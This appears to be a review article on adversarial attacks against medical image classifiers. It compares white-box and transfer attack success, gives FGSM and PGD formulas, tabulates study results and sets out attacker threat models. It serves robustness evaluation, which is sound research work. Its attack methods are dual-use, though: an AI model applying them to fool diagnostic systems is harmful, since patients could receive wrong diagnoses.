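# White-box and transfer attack success in medical imaging studies: measuring and reporting the gap

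## White-box and transfer attacks, and why their success differs

A diagnostic image classifier is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each condition it covers. Users usually read the score as a probability, and a threshold (often 0.5) turns it into a yes or a no. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three typical classifiers, one each for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and melanoma in dermoscopy (magnified photography of the skin). Other classifiers return many scores at once. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained chest X-ray networks with 15 outputs, for 14 pathologies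 and "no finding".

The network receives the image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to those numbers, computed so that the classifier gives a wrong answer while a person notices little or no difference. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and it can only be interpreted alongside the intensity scale. Bortsova and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.02 on intensities running from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the range, or about two and a half grey levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same ε would allow changes twice as large.

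In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the target model (the classifier to be fooled) and uses them to compute the perturbation, the change made to the image. In a transfer attack, the attacker has only a different network, the surrogate model. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and submits the altered image to the target without further changes. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to find a perturbation, without using the target's weights or necessarily a surrogate. Many papers call transfer attacks "black-box", but that term also covers query attacks, so it doesn't identify which kind of attack produced a result.

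The difference can be large. In the dermoscopy test by Finlayson and colleagues, the white-box attack reduced the target's accuracy to 0%, while a transfer attack from a separately trained network of the same architecture reduced it to 37.9%.

### How to compute the perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct answer a high score and large when it does not. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter.

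Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights of the network, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient just described. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε in a single step.

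Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Bortsova and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01, so without the projection a pixel could have moved by 0.2, ten times their budget. Mądry and colleagues also start from a random point inside the budget; the version without a random start is often called I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM.

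For a transfer attack both formulas stay as they are, except that the surrogate's weights $\theta'$ replace $\theta$.

### What a step loses on the way to another model

For a small enough perturbation δ, the target's loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixels:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient at the image and the dot means multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the best choice is to push each one by ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, which is the FGSM step. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of $g_t$, written $\varepsilon\lVert g_t\rVert_1$.

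An attacker with a surrogate pushes each pixel in the direction of the surrogate's gradient $g_s$ instead. The target's loss then rises by only $\varepsilon\, g_t\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the effect that survives:

$$r = \frac{g_t\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1}$$

The step helps the attacker at pixels where the two gradients agree in sign and hurts where they disagree, so $r$ equals one minus twice the fraction of the target's total gradient magnitude at disagreeing pixels. It ranges from 1 (full agreement) to −1 (full disagreement, where the step makes the target more certain of the right answer).

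Take an image of three pixels and a target gradient of (3, −1, 2), whose absolute values sum to 6.

| Gradient used for the step | Signs | Rise in target's loss | Share kept (r) | Rise in surrogate's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own (3, −1, 2) | +, −, + | 6ε | 1 | – |
| Surrogate (1, 2, 1) | +, +, + | 4ε | 4/6 | 4ε |
| Surrogate (1, 2, −1) | +, +, − | 0 | 0 | 4ε |
| Surrogate (−1, 2, −1) | −, +, − | −6ε | −1 | 4ε |

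The surrogate (1, 2, 1) is wrong about the middle pixel, but the target hardly depends on that pixel, so the attack keeps two thirds of its effect. If the surrogate is also wrong about the third pixel, the attack has no effect on the target. The loss of each of the three surrogates rises by the same 4ε, so an attacker who watches only the surrogate cannot tell these cases apart.

An attack succeeds only if it raises the loss enough to change the model's answer. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, so with a threshold of 0.5 the answer flips once the loss passes ln 2, about 0.693. If three images get probabilities of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 on the correct answer, flipping them takes rises of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.18. If all three had the gradient above and ε were 0.02, the white-box step would add 0.12 and flip two of them, while the surrogate that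 keeps 4/6 of that rise would add 0.08 and flip one. Tripling the budget ε would make both attacks flip all three, removing the difference in success without changing how well the gradients agree. A success rate reported without its budget is therefore very weak evidence of how similar two models are.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise of equal size has so little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero, so the effects of the individual pixel changes cancel on average. In a computed perturbation, these effects add up. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

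### Gradient size, alignment and a stable surrogate

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out this first-order argument in general form and derived three quantities from it.

The size of the target's gradient multiplies the effects of white-box and transfer attacks alike, so a target with steep gradients is easier to attack either way. Gradient alignment determines how much of the white-box effect, which is the maximum, a surrogate can achieve. Demontis and colleagues measure alignment as the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which equals this share exactly when the budget limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation. With a per-pixel budget, the corresponding measure is $r$, which can differ considerably from the cosine. For the surrogate (1, 2, 1), the cosine is 0.33 and $r$ is 0.67. Studies that report alignment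 alongside a per-pixel attack should probably report $r$, or at least state which measure they use.

Demontis and colleagues define the variability of the surrogate's loss as the variance of that loss when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples from the same population. If the loss at a given image would change a lot with retraining, the peak that the attack climbed was partly an accident of one training set, and there is little reason to expect the target to have a peak in the same place.

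They tested this on data that included images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained targets on 5,900 images and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and repeated everything ten times. They used several kinds of classifier, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version (regularisation penalises complexity). Within each kind, the less complex targets had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Attacks made with surrogates whose loss was more variable transferred worse. Alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its error under white-box attack, as the derivation predicts.

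Alignment also takes little computation, since it requires only two gradients per image and no attack. A hospital or developer can compute it when testing its own model, but the attacker cannot, because they lack the target's gradient. Gradient size and loss variability are harder to use. Demontis and colleagues warn that both can be compared only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so a convolutional network with larger gradients than a vision transformer is not necessarily more vulnerable. The study also used small models and no medical data.

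The evidence on gradient alignment is mixed for deeper networks. Mądry and colleagues trained the same digit-recognition network twice from different random starting weights and found that the two copies' gradients on the same image were somewhat correlated, while gradients from unrelated images were not. When they trained both copies on FGSM-attacked images, the correlation dropped and attacks transferred less well, as expected if gradient alignment explains transfer. But *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared several large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that their gradients were almost at right angles, even though attacks transferred between them.

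These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so a perturbation with random signs would typically give an $r$ of a few thousandths if the gradient were spread evenly (more if it is concentrated in a few regions). An $r$ of 0.05 would look "almost orthogonal" in a table but would still be many times what chance produces. If the white-box step is thirty times larger than needed to cross the threshold, 5% of it is still enough to cross.

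### Where the straight-line account fails

The derivation is exact for one step on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with logistic regression on handwritten threes and sevens, where FGSM at ε = 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, and they seem to be especially nonlinear in the FGSM direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along a line through the image and found significantly more bends in that direction than in random ones. Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations correlated less with the original gradient as the budget grew, and a few pointed against it.

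*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reports that the loss around medical images is extremely sharp compared with natural images, and attributes this to networks larger than the task needs. Steep slopes increase the effect of a small perturbation budget, but sharp curvature makes the straight-line estimate inaccurate at smaller perturbations. It is therefore hard to tell from this finding alone whether the transfer gap should be wider or narrower for medical images.

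An attack can also depart from a straight line by taking many steps. Each PGD step follows the gradient at a new point, so the attack follows the curves in the loss of the network that supplies the gradients, which is the target in a white-box attack and the surrogate in a transfer attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used a ResNet-50 to generate both kinds of attack at ε = 16/255 of the intensity range. Going from one step to ten raised success on the ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered success on a different network, VGG-16, from 54.6% to 36.5%. The extra steps had fitted the perturbation to the ResNet-50, which attacks designed to transfer try to prevent.

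Extra steps do not always weaken transfer attacks, though. Mądry and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a budget of 8 grey levels out of 255. The surrogates for these figures were separately initialised networks with the same design and training. The figures give accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Target (ordinary training) | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transferred | PGD (7 steps), white-box | PGD (7 steps), transferred |
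|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 27.5% | 32.9% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Wide network | 32.7% | 21.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Here PGD transferred far better than FGSM. This disagrees with Wang and colleagues, most likely because the surrogate was nearly identical to the target, so an attack that closely fitted the surrogate also fitted the target. The two experiments also differ in data and budget, so this is a guess.

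### Decision boundaries that lie close together

Gradients describe the slope at the starting image. Another approach is to look at the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where its answer changes. An attack succeeds if it moves the image across this boundary.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. From each test digit, they moved in a straight line in a chosen direction until the first model changed its answer, did the same for a second model, and compared the two distances. For a pair of neural networks, in the direction of an attack on the first, the average distance to the first boundary was 1.64 and the two boundaries were 0.32 apart. (These are Euclidean lengths over the whole image and are not comparable with a per-pixel ε.) The attack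 had a length of 5, so it went well past the first boundary and usually past the second. When the second network was trained on attacked images (adversarial training), the separation rose to 0.63, still far too little to stop the attack.

The boundaries were also close in other directions, including along the line from an ordinary digit to the nearest digit of another class. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* also found well-aligned boundaries among its ImageNet networks, even though their gradients were nearly orthogonal. So for large networks, boundary closeness seems to explain why transfer happens at all better than gradient alignment does. It also predicts that transfer should fail when the attack stops just past the surrogate's boundary. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate stops there, so it will tend to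 show a wide gap for a reason that has little to do with the target.

Whether two models are close depends on the models and the data, and Tramèr and colleagues built a case where they are not. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier for images of threes and sevens, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. Then they altered two centre pixels in every image so that the pair had equal signs in sevens and opposite signs in threes. A linear model cannot use that clue, but the quadratic model came to depend on it. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not work on the other. A target model can therefore be very fragile even when the transfer gap is wide.

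Researchers have not agreed on one explanation for why attacks transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists boundary similarity, gradient similarity and smoothness of the loss as possible explanations, and notes conflicting results on whether attacks that end in a flat region of the loss transfer better. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) still start from the three factors of Demontis and colleagues and the shared boundaries of Tramèr and colleagues in proposing how to test for transfer risk.

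### The transfer gap

The attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack works. The transfer gap is the difference between two such rates on one target model:

$$\text{transfer gap} = \text{white-box success on the target} - \text{transfer success on the target}$$

with the same images and the same perturbation budget in both terms. It measures what the attacker loses by not having the target's weights.

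The white-box and transfer attacks should also use the same algorithm. Otherwise, the difference between them reflects both the attacker's access to the model and the choice of algorithm. For the narrow network in the CIFAR-10 table, transfer trails the white-box attack by 5.4 percentage points with both FGSM and PGD. If transferred PGD is compared with white-box FGSM, transfer appears to lead by 20.9 points, but only because FGSM is the weaker algorithm.

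The gap can also be negative when both attacks use the same algorithm, as it is for the wide network in both columns. The white-box and transfer figures may come from different training runs, which could explain part of this. Someone who has the target's weights can also train a surrogate, so their best available attack is at least as good as the best transfer attack. A negative gap therefore means that the white-box attack, as run, was too weak. Demontis and colleagues, who found the same result in attacks on training data, suggest that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better optimum. Some defences also cause a negative gap by making the gradient less useful to the attack while leaving the decision boundary roughly where it was, which Tramèr and colleagues call gradient masking.

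Studies often report success on the surrogate next to success on the target. This compares two models, each with its own vulnerability, so the difference is not the transfer gap. The two are easily confused, partly because Wang and colleagues, like many others, call the surrogate the "white-box model". In the three-pixel example, the step computed on the surrogate (1, 2, 1) gains 4ε on both the surrogate and the target, a difference of zero, but the white-box step on the target would have gained 6ε. In the FGSM results of Wang and colleagues, success was 49.2% on the ResNet-50 surrogate and 54.6% on VGG-16. Subtracting gives −5.4 points, which could be misread as the attack doing better without the target's weights. Measuring the transfer gap for VGG-16 requires one more experiment, an FGSM attack computed on VGG-16 itself.

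Some papers instead compute the transfer rate over fewer images. Tramèr and colleagues include only images that both models originally classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the surrogate. This is a sensible way to study transfer itself, but it leaves out the attack's failures on the surrogate. If an attack fools the surrogate on 50 of 100 images, and 45 of those also fool the target, the filtered rate is 90%, though the attack may have fooled the target on as few as 45 of the 100. Subtracting that 90% from a white-box rate over all 100 images does not give a transfer gap either.

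## What the medical imaging studies tested and found

Many medical imaging studies run only a white-box attack, so they cannot give a transfer gap. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) ran both white-box and transfer attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and dermoscopy images. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) tested both on chest X-rays. More recently, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) and *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), which used MRI scans, also reported results for both attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates for both too, but the table omits them because the networks kept general-purpose ImageNet weights and were never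 trained for diagnosis.

The table gives the target's accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on the same images before any attack.

| Study | Target | Surrogate | Attack | Clean | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Retina, ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 91.0% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| | Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 94.9% | 0.00% | 15.1% |
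| | Dermoscopy, ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | PGD, ε = 0.02 | 87.6% | 0.00% | 37.9% |
| | Retina, ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | Patch | 91.0% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| | Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | Patch | 94.9% | 0.00% | 9.7% |
| | Dermoscopy, ResNet-50 | Another ResNet-50 | Patch | 87.6% | 0.00% | 1.37% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Chest X-ray, Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet-Large | Five gradient attacks | 70–71% | 0% | 43–52% |
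| | Chest X-ray, NASNet-Large | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Five gradient attacks | 72–73% | 0–1% | 51–59% |
| Ghamizi and colleagues | Chest X-ray, six DenseNet-121s | DenseNet-121s trained on other data | PGD, ε = 1/255 | Not given | 1.6–13.8% | 1.3–15.8% |
| Deem and colleagues | Brain MRI, Dilation3 | Similar networks | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | About 96% | About 63% | 63–70% |
| | Brain MRI, Dilation3 | BrainNeXt | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | About 96% | About 63% | About 85–90% |

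Subtracting the white-box column from the transfer column gives the gap in accuracy points. This is a rough transfer gap because it counts images that the target model misclassified before the attack. For the brain MRI rows, the clean accuracy and the BrainNeXt result are estimates from the drops that Deem and colleagues report.

### A surrogate with the target's own architecture

Finlayson and colleagues built each classifier by fine-tuning ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. For the transfer attack, they ran 20 steps of PGD on a surrogate, a separately trained ResNet-50. Their attacker lacks the classifier's weights but has guessed its architecture correctly, and nothing in their description suggests that the surrogate was trained on different images. They argue that nearly all successful published medical classifiers are fine-tuned from one of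 a few ImageNet networks, which would make the architecture easy to guess. That seems fair, but guessing the architecture does not give an attacker the training data.

They state ε = 0.02 without an intensity scale, so the budget could be about 2.5 or about 5 grey levels out of 255.

The gap also looks much smaller in AUROC than in accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a diseased image gets a higher score than a healthy one (0.5 is guessing, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking). White-box PGD reduced it to 0.000 on all three tasks, while transfer reduced it to 0.002 on retinal photographs, 0.014 on chest X-rays and 0.071 on dermoscopy. On dermoscopy, the transfer attack therefore made a benign lesion outrank a melanoma in about 93% of pairs, yet the target model still classified 37.9% of the images correctly. This is possible because AUROC doesn't depend on the classification threshold. If most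 attacked images score on the same side of the 0.5 threshold, the predictions for one class stay correct even when the ranking is almost completely reversed.

The patch rows come from a different kind of attack, in which the attacker pastes a visible square, called an adversarial patch, onto the image. Finlayson and colleagues optimised each patch over the whole training set, with random positions and rotations, so that it would work on any image. There was no limit on how much each pixel inside the square could change.

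The gap was smaller with the patch than with PGD on dermoscopy (1.4 points versus 37.9) and chest X-rays (9.7 versus 15.1), but slightly larger on retinal photographs (3.6 versus almost nothing). The gap therefore depends heavily on the attack, even between two networks of the same design. The dermoscopy gap may have shrunk because a patch has to work on thousands of images, which makes it less able to exploit details peculiar to the surrogate, and because it may change its pixels by any amount, which can make it strong enough to succeed even if it loses some effect in transfer.

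A patch also hides part of the image, which could reduce accuracy by itself. As a control, the study used patches made from the natural images that the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. Accuracy fell only to 78.5% on retinal photographs, 92.1% on chest X-rays and 67.5% on dermoscopy, so most of the damage from the adversarial patches came from their computed content. The chest X-ray result is weaker evidence for this because AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, close to guessing. Accuracy probably stayed high because healthy images dominate the test set, so that a classifier that labels nearly every image healthy is right most of the time.

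### Different architectures, and attacks that stop early

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, the same public X-ray collection that Finlayson and colleagues used, but found much weaker transfer. They trained two large convolutional networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, to separate images with any of 14 diseases from images with none. They trained one version of each network with max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small region) and one with average pooling. They attacked 200 test images with five gradient-based methods, including FGSM and PGD, and used each architecture as the surrogate for the other.

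The white-box attacks left accuracy at 0% or 1%. The transferred attacks left it between 43% and 59%, a loss of 18% to 39% of the clean accuracy. In the chest X-ray test by Finlayson and colleagues, transferred attacks removed 84% of the clean accuracy. With 200 images, chance can move an accuracy near 50% by about 7 points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference.

Several design choices could explain this. The surrogate had a different architecture from the target, and both networks started from random weights. Networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights probably still share many features, which should help attacks transfer. The classification tasks also differed. Finlayson and colleagues separated pneumothorax from "no finding" with a clean accuracy of 94.9%, while the networks in this study reached only 70% to 73% on a mixed group of diseases.

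There is more direct evidence that the attacks also stopped at different points. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used a line search to find the smallest perturbation that fooled the network, so their attacks stopped close to the decision boundary. After successful attacks on diseased images, the networks' probabilities ranged only from about 0.50 to 0.55. In the white-box PGD test by Finlayson and colleagues, the average confidence in the wrong answer was 100%. Stopping close to the boundary tends to widen the gap between white-box and transfer success.

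For any one target, accuracy after transfer differed by at most 3 points between the five gradient attacks, although they search in quite different ways. This is roughly what one would expect if the stopping rule mattered more than the algorithm. However, the two studies differ in architecture, starting weights, task and stopping rule, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

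Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also report results for attacks that need no gradients. They list these as white-box whenever they built and tested the attack on the same network. But the attacks use only the network's outputs, so they are query attacks when built on the target itself.

| Attack on the target's own outputs | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 3–6% |
| Contrast reduction | 10–41% |
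| Added Gaussian noise | 14–48% |
| Local search for sensitive pixels | 32–72% |
| Changing one pixel | 70–73% (no effect) |

The study describes these attacks as almost unsuccessful, which does not match the figures for blur. However, people could easily see the changes in most of the blurred, low-contrast and noisy images, so the comparison with gradient attacks is not one of equal perturbations. In one transfer test, contrast-reduced images built on NASNet-Large raised the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 rather than lowering it, from 70% to 81% (with max pooling).

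### How often chest X-ray studies tested transfer

Ghamizi and colleagues audited 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, published from 2018 to 2021. Eleven tested only white-box attacks. Nine used a single architecture, nine reduced the task to two classes, and each paper drew its conclusions from only one dataset. According to the audit, five papers used ChestX-ray14, five used COVID-19 images and four used a pneumonia collection.

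In the audit, an attack is "gray-box" if the attacker has the target's dataset but not the model, and "black-box" if the attacker has neither. Of the five papers that went beyond white-box access, four tested gray-box attacks, including both 2018 studies described above, and the fifth tested an attack through a programming interface. So up to 2021, the audited papers contain little or no evidence about attackers who have to train a surrogate on images from elsewhere, as most outsiders would when a hospital's data is private.

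Only two of the 16 papers tested strong defences. Fourteen used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but Ghamizi and colleagues judged that the papers ran them with very few steps and small budgets. Using few steps makes a white-box attack look weaker than it could be, which makes the gap look smaller.

### The 100% figure without its access condition

Later papers often repeat white-box results without saying that they are white-box. For example, Ghamizi and colleagues write that PGD achieved a 100% success rate on the pneumothorax classifier of Finlayson and colleagues. That is correct for white-box PGD, but under the transfer attack in the same experiment, the classifier was still correct 15.1% of the time. They also say that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found a 100% success rate for gradient-based attacks, although accuracy in that study never fell below 43% under transfer attacks.

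*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) reports the attacker's access less consistently. Its review of earlier work describes one result as white-box, a performance drop of up to 100%. It also lists drops of up to 90%, 75% and 63% from other studies, but gives only the name of the attack, FGSM or PGD. Neither name indicates the access level, so anyone citing these figures has to check the original experiment to find out which network supplied the gradients.

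The missing condition also makes the 100% figure harder to dispute properly. Ghamizi and colleagues call the 100% claims "far from true" based on their own experiment, which combined white-box and transfer attacks. They took six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different chest X-ray collection or mix of collections, and attacked each network with perturbations built on that network and on the other five. All the attacks used PGD with 25 steps and ε = 1/255, a single grey level, on images from ChestX-ray14. A prediction counted as correct if the network's top-ranked label, out of 18, matched the top true label.

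White-box and transfer accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points for any pair of networks. On three of the six targets, the white-box attack did slightly worse than every transfer attack. This looks like near-perfect transfer between networks trained on different data, which would be important.

Another possible explanation is that the transferred perturbations had almost no effect. For the network trained on ChestX-ray14, accuracy was between 15.7% and 15.8% whichever of the other five networks supplied the attack, as it would be if accuracy on this measure had been about 15.7% before any attack. Such a low starting accuracy is plausible because an image with no disease label has no top true label to match, and 107 of the 200 images from this collection in Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' random test sample had no disease label. Ghamizi and colleagues give no clean accuracy on this measure,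 so the experiment cannot distinguish perfect transfer from no transfer. They also found that accuracy on this measure rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew, and suspected that 25 steps were too few. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the 100% figures, which also came from other networks, other measures and mostly larger perturbations.

### What newer studies confirm and change

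Deem and colleagues confirm that attacks built on a similar surrogate can work almost as well as attacks built on the target's own weights. They trained seven networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. BrainNet is a modified ResNet-101, the Dilation networks add filters that sample pixels spaced further apart, and the BrainNeXt networks follow ResNeXt, a design that splits each block into parallel paths. When images were reduced to 160 × 160 pixels and training used no random flips or rotations, white-box FGSM at ε = 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1) lowered Dilation3's accuracy to about 63%. Attacks transferred from similar networks also lowered its accuracy to below 70%, so the gap was at most about 7 points.

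Attacks built on BrainNeXt networks lowered the same target's accuracy by only 6 to 11 points, a gap of more than 20 points from the same white-box result. The gap can therefore be small or large for the same target, algorithm and budget, depending on which surrogate the researchers choose. If Deem and colleagues had tested only BrainNeXt surrogates, Dilation3 would have looked well protected against transfer attacks.

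The white-box figure is also far from the 0% that Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2018, although ε = 0.03 allows a larger change than their PGD attacks did. Much of the difference is probably because FGSM takes only one step. The gap is small in both this study and the 2018 retinal test, but both attacks were moderately successful in this study and almost completely successful in the retinal test. Readers can tell these situations apart only if a paper reports the two figures separately.

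More steps did not make transfer much stronger in this study. Deem and colleagues report a lowest accuracy of 60.35% for Dilation3 under transferred PGD, with 20 steps and the same ε of 0.03. FGSM with a larger ε of 0.05 reduced the model's accuracy to 59.98%.

White-box PGD can also have little effect. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested three networks on atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. PGD lowered their ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas in 2018 it had lowered a ResNet-50's to 0.000 on pneumothorax. A result this weak probably reflects how the attack ran more than the network's robustness.

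Pal and colleagues mainly studied a newer kind of attack, in which an image generator redraws the X-ray, guided by the target's gradients. It lowered the same ResNet's AUROC to 0.565. They did not measure transfer, which they name as future work, so their results cover only white-box attacks. In their test with many diseases, a clinician's reading also changed for about 26% of the altered images. Some apparent successes may therefore be cases where the generator changed the visible disease and the classifier responded reasonably.

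Other recent work aims to improve transfer. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional architectures, using each as a surrogate for the others. On tasks with several disease classes, ordinary PGD succeeded on 16% to 33% of skin images and 52% to 94% of retinal photographs. Finlayson and colleagues also found skin images harder to attack than retinal photographs. The new method, LatAtk, concentrates the perturbation on the lesion and disrupts the features that the surrogate relies on most. It succeeded on 43% to 86% of skin images and 78% to 94% of retinal photographs. The study reports no white-box rates, and it gives the maximum perturbation as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, so the absolute figures are hard to use.

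Attacks can also transfer between networks that differ much more in design than the two chest X-ray networks of 2018. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a vision transformer trained on pathology slides to compute a single noise pattern, which they added to every image. On one tissue collection, the pattern reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the convolutional network KimiaNet from 92.75% to 46.89%, and that of another, CSCO, from 83.14% to 20.01%. It could change a pixel by up to 20, apparently in grey levels out of 255. That is at least four times the limit used by Finlayson and colleagues, so the result does not show that smaller perturbations would transfer equally well.

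For some newer commercial models, outside researchers can measure transfer success but not the transfer gap, because the white-box figure requires the model's weights, which they don't have. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked models that read a medical image and describe the diagnosis in words, including the commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They built the perturbations on four openly available image encoders, with ε = 16/255, and had a language model score how far the diagnosis had shifted to a plausible wrong one. The score was about 0.75 for an open Qwen model and just under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

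## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know

How well an attack works depends on what the attacker has access to. Ghosh and colleagues had to attack GPT-5 without its weights. An OpenAI employee with the weights could have run a white-box attack on the same images, and would probably have done better. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

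Bortsova and colleagues knew of no earlier robustness study in medical imaging that had explicitly formulated a threat model. In theirs, the attacker wants to cause any wrong answer, can change only the input image, must keep the change subtle and cannot query the target model.

Going from the most knowledge of the target to the least, an attacker might have:

1. The target's weights. This allows a white-box attack. Vendor staff who build or maintain the model may have the weights, and so may a hospital employee if the hospital trained the model itself or stores a readable copy. In federated learning, where several hospitals train one model together, every participant receives weights. For open-source models, anyone can download them.
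2. The target's architecture and training data, but not its weights. This is enough to train a close copy. A former employee or research partner could be in this position, and so could an outsider if the vendor used a public dataset and published the design.
3. Similar data only. A hospital employee with access to the image archive, or a research group elsewhere, has the right type of image from other patients but has to guess the architecture.
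4. Public models only. An outsider without suitable medical images can still build an attack on networks that anyone can download, as Ghosh and colleagues did.

Query access belongs on a separate line because it can accompany any of these. A customer of a cloud diagnostic service may be able to send it thousands of images while knowing nothing about its design, and someone who has stolen the training data may have no way to query the model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2024) classifies attacks in a similar way, by whether the attacker can send queries, how detailed the answers are, and how much useful data the attacker already has.

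A person's role does not determine how much they know about the model. Bortsova and colleagues expect that some attackers would already work inside the healthcare system and might, for example, want to influence what an insurer pays. Such a person may be able to alter an image easily without having access to the vendor's weights, while an engineer at the vendor may have the weights but no way to alter a hospital's images. Every attack in this list also requires a way to get the altered image to the target. The ways Pal and colleagues mention are changing the image before the model reads it, compromising the systems that process images, and modifying data in transit.

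### Attackers who have part of the model

An attacker can have a model's weights without its training data. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested this case in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*. They attacked networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on skin lesions, retinal scans or chest X-rays. They used a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern added to every image. The algorithm builds this pattern by going through a set of images and adding small FGSM-based changes. The set would normally be the medical training images, but Minagi and colleagues used 100,000 everyday photographs.

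The attacker in Minagi and colleagues' study needs the target's weights, because the algorithm takes its gradients from the medical classifier itself. Minagi and colleagues stress in their abstract that the attacker needs no medical images, which makes the attack sound like an outsider's, but they acknowledge in their discussion that the attacks are not completely black-box.

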